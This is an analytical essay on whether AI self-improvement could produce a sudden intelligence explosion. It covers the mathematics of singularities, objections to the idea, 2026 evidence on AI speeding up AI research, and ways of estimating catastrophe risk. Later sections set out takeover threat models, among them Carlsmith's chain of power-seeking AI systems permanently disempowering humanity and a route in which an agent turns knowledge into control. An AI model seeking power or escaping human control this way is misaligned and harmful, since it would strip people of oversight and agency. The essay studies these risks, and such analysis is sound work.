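Ord begins with the equation dA/dt = A log A. The logarithm rises without limit, so the percentage growth rate does too, and A eventually overtakes every exponential. He calls this super-exponential growth, though A remains finite at every date. If A starts at e (about 2.7), it reaches 15 at t = 1, about 1,600 at t = 2 and about 500 million at t = 3.

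If A grows at speed f(A), a small step dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time A needs to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the total is 1. For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, because going from any value of A to its square takes 0.69 units of time, whether from 10 to 100 or from a million to a trillion, and reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings.

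Ord suggests that this equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A, because having more colleagues to learn from makes each researcher slightly more productive. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier defended the same equation for the same reason. Although he is famous for predicting a technological singularity, he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

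Writers on AI use "singularity" in two ways. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses the word only for growth that becomes infinite at a finite time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that people commonly apply it to any rapid takeoff.

Ord admits that A log A would be a curiosity by itself. A little more fishing out would make growth slower than exponential, and a slightly higher power of A would make it reach infinity in finite time. His second argument is much stronger.

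### Why the length of each round matters

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain instantly made the AI better at research. In practice somebody has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time.

If r = 2 again but the improvement comes in rounds, each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each round takes one unit of time, A is only 2 at t = 1, when the continuous version becomes infinite. A stays finite at every later time too, because only finitely many rounds happen before any given time, and each adds a finite amount.

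The only way to get infinite growth is to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time, so the rounds have to keep getting shorter. Let T_n be the length of round n, and let A_n be the capability after it. Ord's Singularity Theorem states that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... is finite.
- A_n eventually passes every finite level.

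The proof has three cases. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds are over by any given date, so A is still finite. If A_n never passes some level, even infinitely many rounds won't take it past that level. If the sum is finite and A_n is unbounded, all the rounds are over by a finite date, and A passes every level before then.

For capability to grow without limit in a finite time, the rounds of self-improvement must shrink fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum slowly grows without limit. If the total is finite, adding one unit of capability per round is enough.

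Ord's conclusion still holds when research doesn't come in neat rounds, as it doesn't in a real lab, where many projects run at once and results arrive all the time. If every improvement takes at least a month to affect later research, what happens this month depends only on capabilities the lab had before the month began, which were finite. So capability is still finite at the end of the month, and the same reasoning applies to the next month.

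Whether growth is singular is a surprisingly poor guide to how dangerous it would be. Ord compares two loops, and we can calculate how fast each grows. In the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... months, and each multiplies A by 2^A. This loop never reaches infinity, but if A starts at 1, it becomes a number with 620 digits after four rounds, or just over two months. In the second, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches infinity after about 100 months, but one month before that, A has gained only about 461. The first loop is therefore far more worrying for anyone concerned about a sudden jump, even though it has no singularity.

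### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

Ord illustrates the theorem with a model from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the work. AI researchers then take over. They run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4, speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

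Solomonoff's original version, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that someone would steadily buy machines to add to the research community. The date of the infinite point then depends on the budget. If a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists at the starting price, the infinite point comes in between four and five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Solomonoff guessed that the process might begin 40 years after the paper, with yearly purchases of machines equal to a tenth of the community, which would put the infinite point around 2036.

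He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years instead of infinite growth.

A floor on the generation time would be enough to break the pattern. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because training a model and making chips take time however clever the researchers are. The first four doublings are unchanged, but the fifth takes three months instead of six weeks:

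| Doubling | Time it takes | Finished at | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | Year 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | Year 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | Year 3.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 months | Year 3.75 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 months | Year 4 | 32 |

At year 4, when speed in the original model becomes infinite, speed in this one is 32 times what it was at the start. It then doubles four times a year, which is a sixteenfold increase, so it reaches 512 times the starting speed at year 5 and 8,192 times at year 6. At the old human pace, it would have been 8 times the starting speed by year 6.

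So the floor removes the infinity but still allows very rapid growth, at a rate that depends heavily on the floor's height. If no doubling could take less than a year, speed would be 8 times the starting value at year 4 and would then double every year. With a floor of one month, it would be 64 times the starting value at year 4 and would then grow about 4,000-fold a year.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found a similar limit in a model with a delay. He borrows the reproduction number R from epidemiology, where it is the number of new infections that each infection causes. In his model, R compares how much an advance in AI helps later research with how much harder the next advance has become. In terms of Jones's equation, R is λ divided by β. If R is above 1, the effects of an advance grow from one development cycle to the next, but at most R-fold per cycle.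 If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, they can at most double every six months, however much computing power the lab adds.

Labs also learn from each other, which can push R above 1. Suppose each of two labs has an R of 0.7 from its own advances and gains another 0.5 from the other lab's. Neither would be self-amplifying alone, but together they have an R of 1.2. Measuring one lab in isolation could therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

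### Phases and ceilings

Ord thinks generation time probably has a floor. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and finding a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But that software is only a small part of what makes an AI capable, so he expects these rewrites to stop yielding improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

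If each round improves capability by a roughly constant percentage, he thinks an intelligence explosion might go as follows:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential during this phase.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
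4. Capability nears a ceiling and levels off.

Someone who measured growth only while its rate was rising might fit a curve that goes to infinity, and the curve could match the data well for years.

Human population has followed a similar pattern. For most of history, it grew faster as it got larger, and in 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a formula that fitted the record well. It predicted an infinite population in November 2026. Thorstad uses this forecast as a warning against projecting rapid growth forward. That month has now passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion. Although the forecast was wrong, the population has still nearly tripled since 1960, when it was about 3 billion.

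An intelligence explosion could reach its ceiling at several levels. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and within the solar system its computers could draw power from only one star. An explosion might stop long before those limits, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or at the most that anyone can learn from the available data. Ord adds that it might stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it. An explosion therefore need not end in anything like omniscience, and two explosions could end at very different levels.

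Benthall argues that a system can't get much better at prediction, one important ability, by rewriting its own code. It can combine its evidence with its prior beliefs more accurately, but only until it does so perfectly. It can compute faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better prior beliefs without evidence, and it has to collect new evidence from the outside world. This argument shows that a given machine with given data has a limit, but not that existing systems are near it. Labs also keep giving their AI systems new hardware and data.

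### The problem of measuring intelligence

All of these models need a number for A, but nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. Even if everybody agreed on which of two AI systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide by how much.

In chess, too, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the measure. The Elo rating system gives a player rated 400 points above an opponent odds of about 10 to 1. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by ten every decade, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct because Elo is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength.

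This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments against an intelligence explosion. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in several fields, including chess and Go, where the gains are measured in Elo ratings. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows exponential gains. The odds of winning are such a measure for chess and Go. His other examples, which include weather forecasting and protein folding, don't use Elo, so he could still be right about those.

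Whether growth is super-exponential therefore depends partly on the scale. The scale matters much less to whether growth is singular, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. But some changes of scale can create a singularity. Suppose an AI fails at 4% of its tasks, and the figure falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, then becomes infinite in the fourth year, although the AI has only become completely reliable at those tasks.

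Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first equations gave an infinity that physicists later removed by changing coordinates. He gives the same warning about time horizons, a popular measure of AI progress from the evaluator METR. A system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon could become infinite for a certain kind of computer work while the AI was still worse than people at learning from a few examples or thinking of something new.

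Even a perfect scale wouldn't make an explosion easy to predict. With k = 1 and A starting at 1, A reaches 132 at t = 5 if r = 0.99, 148 if r = 1, and 169 if r = 1.01. These results are within about 30% of each other after more than hundredfold growth, yet only the system with r = 1.01 would reach infinity in finite time. No measurement of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish the three reliably.

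Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming either. If an AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the economists' equation would imply a singularity, but capability would never become infinite if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points. Ord suggests that governments might require leading labs to report their generation times, which would at least show how close those times were to their minimum.

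### How large a jump the models allow

Growth to infinity is implausible. It requires research rounds whose length shrinks towards zero and a capability with no ceiling, and there are good reasons to doubt both. Ord isn't sure that anyone who works on these models believes it will happen. So a model that gives a singularity within six years is best read as showing that its growth becomes too fast for its assumptions to hold at some point before then.

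This is much less reassuring than it sounds, because a jump doesn't have to be infinite to be dangerous. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade's worth of progress each year. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026), he said that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, but he emphasized the "probably".

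A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about ten doublings. If each doubling takes at least three months, all ten could take as little as two and a half years, which is sudden by the three-year standard. If each takes at least a year, they would take at least ten years, which isn't. Both cases are mathematically possible, so to find out which is closer to the truth, we need evidence about how long AI research takes when AI does it and how quickly the good ideas run out.

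## Judging whether it could be sudden: objections and evidence

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI will quickly improve itself far beyond human level: the claim is extraordinary, good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow research down, physics sets limits, and exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance. When he published them in 2024, there was little data on how much AI speeds up AI research. Several groups released such data in the autumn of 2026, so we can now check his reasons against it.

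### How extraordinary a sudden jump would be

Thorstad argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the average person's. He points out that a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years. He thinks such a claim needs many excellent reasons, and that it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that nobody can rule it out.

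Thorstad's argument is about the burden of proof. He says that the hypothesis's defenders have not yet justified more than a low credence in it, and he accepts that his reasons don't make it physically impossible. His claim that its falsity "should be uncontroversial" goes further than this argument supports, because weak arguments for a claim don't show that it is false.

The singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad argues against, is also a stronger claim than that superintelligence will arrive suddenly. An AI could go from human level to well beyond the best experts in two years and then stop improving. That jump would be sudden, even though Thorstad would still be right about the singularity hypothesis.

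History gives some idea of how rare sudden jumps are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched 37 technological trends for single advances that were far ahead of the previous trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports ten that were each worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first nuclear weapons, the transatlantic telegraph and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship several times the size of any before it. The Hiroshima bomb released over 3,000 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and the telegraph cut the time to send a message across the ocean from more than a week to minutes.

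The rate of ten jumps in 37 trends probably overstates how common jumps are, because the group looked for trends where people already suspected one. Many of the trends also covered a century or more, so the chance of a jump in any one decade was much lower. Still, large jumps happen often enough that a claim of one shouldn't be dismissed without consideration. AI could also arrive suddenly without a break in its trend, if the trend is already steep enough.

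### Good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, because the easiest discoveries are made first and the rest are harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies kept adding people and money. Thorstad argues that AI researchers wouldn't solve this problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking.

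The semiconductor figure is less damaging than it seems. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or about 21 times in that period, so an eighteen-fold fall is only about 13% per doubling. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips. If each doubling of computing power also doubled the useful research workforce, the extra workers would easily make up for the 13%. In the growth equation from the previous section, β would be about 0.2, so growth would be faster than exponential if λ were above 0.2.

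The drug figures are more discouraging, because productivity fell more than forty-fold without any comparable improvement in the drugs. Drug research also lacks the feedback loop, because new drugs don't add to the research workforce.

The AI researcher François Chollet compared self-improving AI to science as a whole in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Science already improves itself, he argued, because it produces the computers, instruments and theories that scientists use to do more science. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet progress looked roughly linear to him. He doubted that physics had advanced more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He thought progress had not sped up because problems get harder and larger communities spend more of their effort keeping up with each other.

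Chollet is right that a self-improving system need not explode. But the feedback loop in science is weak. A better telescope doesn't create more astronomers, whose number depends on births, schools and budgets, whereas a more efficient AI lets a lab run more copies of it as researchers the same day. His measure of progress is also subjective, since someone who cares more about lasers than relativity could rank the two halves of the century differently.

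In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked how many times AI software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If this ratio is above one, progress should accelerate once AI does all the research, even with a fixed stock of chips. They thought it was probably above one, though their range of plausible values included lower ones. Forethought cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year, which means efficiency doubles about 1.6 times a year. If total research effort doubled every year, the ratio would be 1.6.

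The weak point in this reply is that the computing power labs used for experiments also grew enormously over the same years. Some of the progress that the calculation attributes to researchers may have come from that added computing power.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers doesn't expect the gains to shrink. His proportionality thesis is that a system's skill at designing other intelligent systems grows in proportion to its own intelligence. So if an AI is 10% more intelligent than its maker, its successor would be at least 10% more intelligent than it is. In support, he suggests that Alan Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance.

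Thorstad answers that one example from the first years of computing, when easy ideas were still plentiful, can't show that the thesis would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. He thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer, and that it is odd to call the gap between Turing's design ability and an average person's small.

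These objections leave the thesis with very little support, but a leap to superintelligence doesn't require it. Suppose the first AI builds a successor 10% more capable than itself, and each later gain is only 95% as large as the one before. The gains shrink toward zero, but capability still grows about sevenfold in total. That is far smaller than the gap Chalmers has in mind for AI++, which is comparable to the gap between a mouse and a person. Whether it would be enough for superintelligence depends on how capable the first AI was.

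### Bottlenecks

Thorstad takes his third reason from work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the rest doesn't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, including one spent waiting for a delivery. If the other nine weeks of work go a hundred times as fast, the project takes 1.09 weeks, so it is only about nine times as fast.

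A tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic. But if bottlenecks took up half the process, a sudden jump would be much less likely, because the largest possible speed-up would be twofold.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, the biologist Luuk (2026) models what happens when experiments limit the pace of research. A scientist who spots a good hypothesis 10% of the time, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which one in ten is good, picks a good one 19% of the time. A perfect judge always picks a good one but is only 5.3 times as fast, because each test takes just as long. Even if good hypotheses were extremely rare, the perfect judge would be at most ten times as fast as this scientist. In Luuk's simulations, the perfect judge finished in 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and in 9.4 when they were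 fast, as in software.

AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers but a large training run can take months. Luuk's scientist also tests one hypothesis at a time, while a lab with enough chips can test hundreds at once.

The most disputed question is whether labs would have enough chips. A lab could have a million AI researchers but too few chips to run their experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how much this would matter. In their simplest model, research labour and computing were substitutes, so more labour could make up for a shortage of chips. Their second model took into account that experiments near the size of the best current models keep getting more expensive. In that model, labour and computing were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold back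 research however many researchers a lab had.

A decade of data from four labs is too little to choose between the models. The choice depends on how much a lab can learn about large AI models from experiments on small ones, and researchers disagree about that.

Bottlenecks can also be less strict than they look. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors were merging about eight times as much code as they used to. Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that this couldn't happen if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck. If that work took up half of everyone's time and nobody could shorten it, faster coding could at most double the output. So people must have been doing the other work faster, skipping some of it, or writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. If the increase was mostly such extra code, it may have brought much less than eight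 times the progress. Kwa thinks the researchers' overall speed-up was plausibly more than twofold, but some of his colleagues disagree.

### Physical limits and linear gains

Thorstad's fourth reason is that he expects AI to meet limits like those that most experts think will end Moore's law. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much power goes through them, and a new factory costs billions. AI surely will meet such limits at some point, but today's chips still use thousands of times the minimum energy that physics allows, and better software doesn't need smaller transistors. This reason is better evidence about where an explosion would end than about whether one could start.

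His fifth reason is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, Thorstad writes, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept. He also relies on the linear gains described in the previous section, in chess, Go, protein folding and other fields.

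The chess and Go results depend on the choice of scale. All of these results also measure the returns to computing power rather than to better ideas, which researchers keep finding. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outperformed every rival at predicting protein structures, mainly because of a new method. Thorstad is probably right that a thousand times the computing power doesn't make a system a thousand times more intelligent. But this would rule out a sudden jump only if labs had no other way to improve their systems.

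### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the speed of AI research comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It looked at benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

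METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On those figures, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 20% without AI's help. People still ran the research and used AI mostly as an assistant.

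Employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But even if the employees were right, the company would be only about twice as fast overall if 55% of the work went 12 times faster and the rest went no faster. Even infinitely fast AI doing that 55% would raise the speed-up only to 2.2, so AI would have to take over more of the work for the company to go much faster.

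There are several reasons to be careful with METR's estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. They also mention disagreements within METR's team. But thezvi notes that the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation.

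METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

### Time horizons and real research tasks

METR also tests public models on tasks that people have timed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software.

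The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR estimates how long a task takes from a handful of human attempts, and for some tasks nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take people two minutes. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early growth look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't affect the recent growth, which is all above 30 minutes.

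The tasks also favour work that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in the same report. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments,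 and that their work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do in practice. He is right about the level, since a simple curve through OpenAI's four figures puts the length of task that agents complete half the time at a little over two hours in October, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. But the same curve puts it at a little under an hour in March, so it doubled about every five months. That is not much slower than METR's trend, though four numbers give only a rough estimate. Naam finds much slower growth in the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. The higher success rate matters for automation because someone has to check the work of an agent that fails half the time.

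OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. Researchers who thought computing power was a strict bottleneck would be unlikely to offer that much. But the trade was hypothetical, so the answers only modestly support the view that labour can substitute for chips.

### Prediction and the choice of experiments

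In November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before any further training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest models. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 40%, and 0.8 means about 45%. METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate the loss to the amount of computation, would have predicted that the decline would slow.

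The sevenfold figure looks large partly because progress in the earlier period was so slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI improved its models in other ways, such as by training them to reason. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits it had little text to test on. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the faster progress mostly to its long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI automation.

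Benthall expected self-improvement to reach a limit in prediction, since no system can predict better than its data allow. A language model's loss can't fall below a certain floor, because nobody could guess every word of a text in advance. Mint's *Explained* reports that OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, but expects each small improvement there to bring a larger gain in ability. If so, a flattening loss curve wouldn't show that progress was ending.

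*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, tests whether AI can choose good experiments. They gave eight open-ended problems in AI research to Claude Opus 5.5 and to 24 human experts. The model and the experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Compared with the best human attempt on each problem, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing. The efficiency of the best models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

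If this result holds up in real labs, it largely answers the worry about chips, because a lab that chooses its experiments twice as well needs half as many. But eight problems are a small sample, and models designed useless evaluations for METR, which shows that good judgement in one kind of research need not carry over to another. Luuk's model also implies that the doublings can't go on for long, because once nearly every experiment is a good one, choosing better adds little.

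### Which of the five reasons still hold

The new data weaken the argument from linear gains the most. Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the loss has recently fallen faster than the scaling laws predicted. Thorstad had invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. Time horizons are one, although they measure software work rather than intelligence.

Ideas in AI may well be getting harder to find, but if so, the extra help from AI has more than made up for it over the past year. This doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's pace doubled while people, money and chips were also increasing rapidly, and nobody has yet seen what happens when AI supplies most of the effort.

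The case for bottlenecks is still strong. An agent that succeeds at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another will speed up some parts of research much more than others, and the slow parts will limit overall progress. Those parts may not stay slow, though, since OpenAI's success rate on longer tasks more than doubled in seven months. Nothing published in 2026 changes the argument from physical limits.

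The remaining objection concerns the burden of proof. Defenders of a sudden jump now have some of the evidence that Thorstad asked for, and a passage to superintelligence in under three years no longer looks extraordinary. At Anthropic's present pace, the next three years would bring six years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles every year, they would bring about twenty. The same can't be said of the full singularity hypothesis as Thorstad defines it. He criticised Chalmers for generalising from a single moment in the history of computing, and the new evidence covers only one year at one company, which is not much longer.

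## Putting a probability on it

There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a probability, so people compare it with similar events, break it into steps and multiply their probabilities, or ask experts. These methods all give rough estimates, and they are useful only once the event is clearly defined.

### Three claims, three numbers

Someone who says "I put it at 10%" might mean that somebody will build a superintelligence this century, that it will arrive suddenly, or that it will cause an existential catastrophe. One person can hold very different credences in the three. Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance that a superintelligence arrives this century and a 25% chance that, if it does, it arrives suddenly. The reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% after a sudden arrival and 5% after a gradual one. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

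0.80 × (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.07.

This reader assigns an 80% probability to superintelligence, 20% to a sudden arrival and 7% to catastrophe. A sudden arrival makes catastrophe more likely, but gradual arrivals still account for three of the seven percentage points.

According to Luuk, a fast catastrophe requires a superintelligent agent to exist, already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it within a couple of weeks, turn that knowledge into control just as quickly, and misuse that control at once. If any of these steps takes years, a fast catastrophe won't happen, but a slow one still could.

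### Comparison with similar events

Past frequencies work fairly well for estimating the risk from asteroids, because craters record past impacts. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates and found that researchers had also used past frequencies for supervolcanoes, nuclear wars and particle physics experiments. Even simple models based on past data can give badly wrong answers. Two teams estimated the chance that influenza research would start a global pandemic, using the same model, in which someone catches the virus in a laboratory and containment then fails, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

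The estimate for superintelligence depends mostly on which past cases count as similar. Past predictions that a technology would end the world have all been wrong, which suggests a tiny risk, although no one would have survived to record a correct one. The emergence of a more intelligent species, humans, suggests a large risk, since the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the chimpanzee argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. People can also shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

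Nobody has a neutral way to choose between these comparisons, so they provide little more than a starting point. Beard and colleagues found that every source discussing the threat from AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke one route to catastrophe into six steps. The route involves AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, and that can plan and understand what they would gain from power. Each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns of the table change the first five estimates by ten percentage points.

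| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
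| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **2%** | **12%** |

Hardly anyone could say whether the third step's probability should be 40% or 50%, but small differences like this, all in the same direction, change the result almost sevenfold. Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10% by May 2022.

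The method is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling on a figure. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's probability for every step except the third, and puts that one at 10%, gets 1.3% overall. They can then see that they disagree with Carlsmith about how hard it is to build safe systems, not about whether powerful ones are coming.

Carlsmith warns of several biases in arguments like this. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. The fifth step, for example, assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so someone who estimates its probability with today's chatbots in mind may go too low. They may also go too high if they overlook that a disaster on that scale might frighten governments into banning some systems.

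The number of steps also affects the estimate, because most people are reluctant to go much above 90% for anything. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, but if somebody splits each step in two and gives every half 90%, the product falls to 28%. Treating the whole argument as one question has the opposite fault, since it hides how many things have to go wrong.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, so Carlsmith calls estimates based on these six premises lower bounds, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, a dictator might use obedient AI systems to take permanent control of the world, without any AI seeking power for itself. If the chain has a 5% chance and all the other routes together have an independent 3% chance, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 8%. Refuting one step in Carlsmith's chain would therefore lower the estimate without bringing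 it to zero.

### Asking AI researchers

Researchers have polled each other about the risk from AI for over fifty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual takeover by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

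Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take part in a poll in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Assuming that such machines would exist at some point, respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% on average. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on general AI, but 8% among the field's most cited authors. The conference-goers were more than twice as likely to reply, which raised the overall average.

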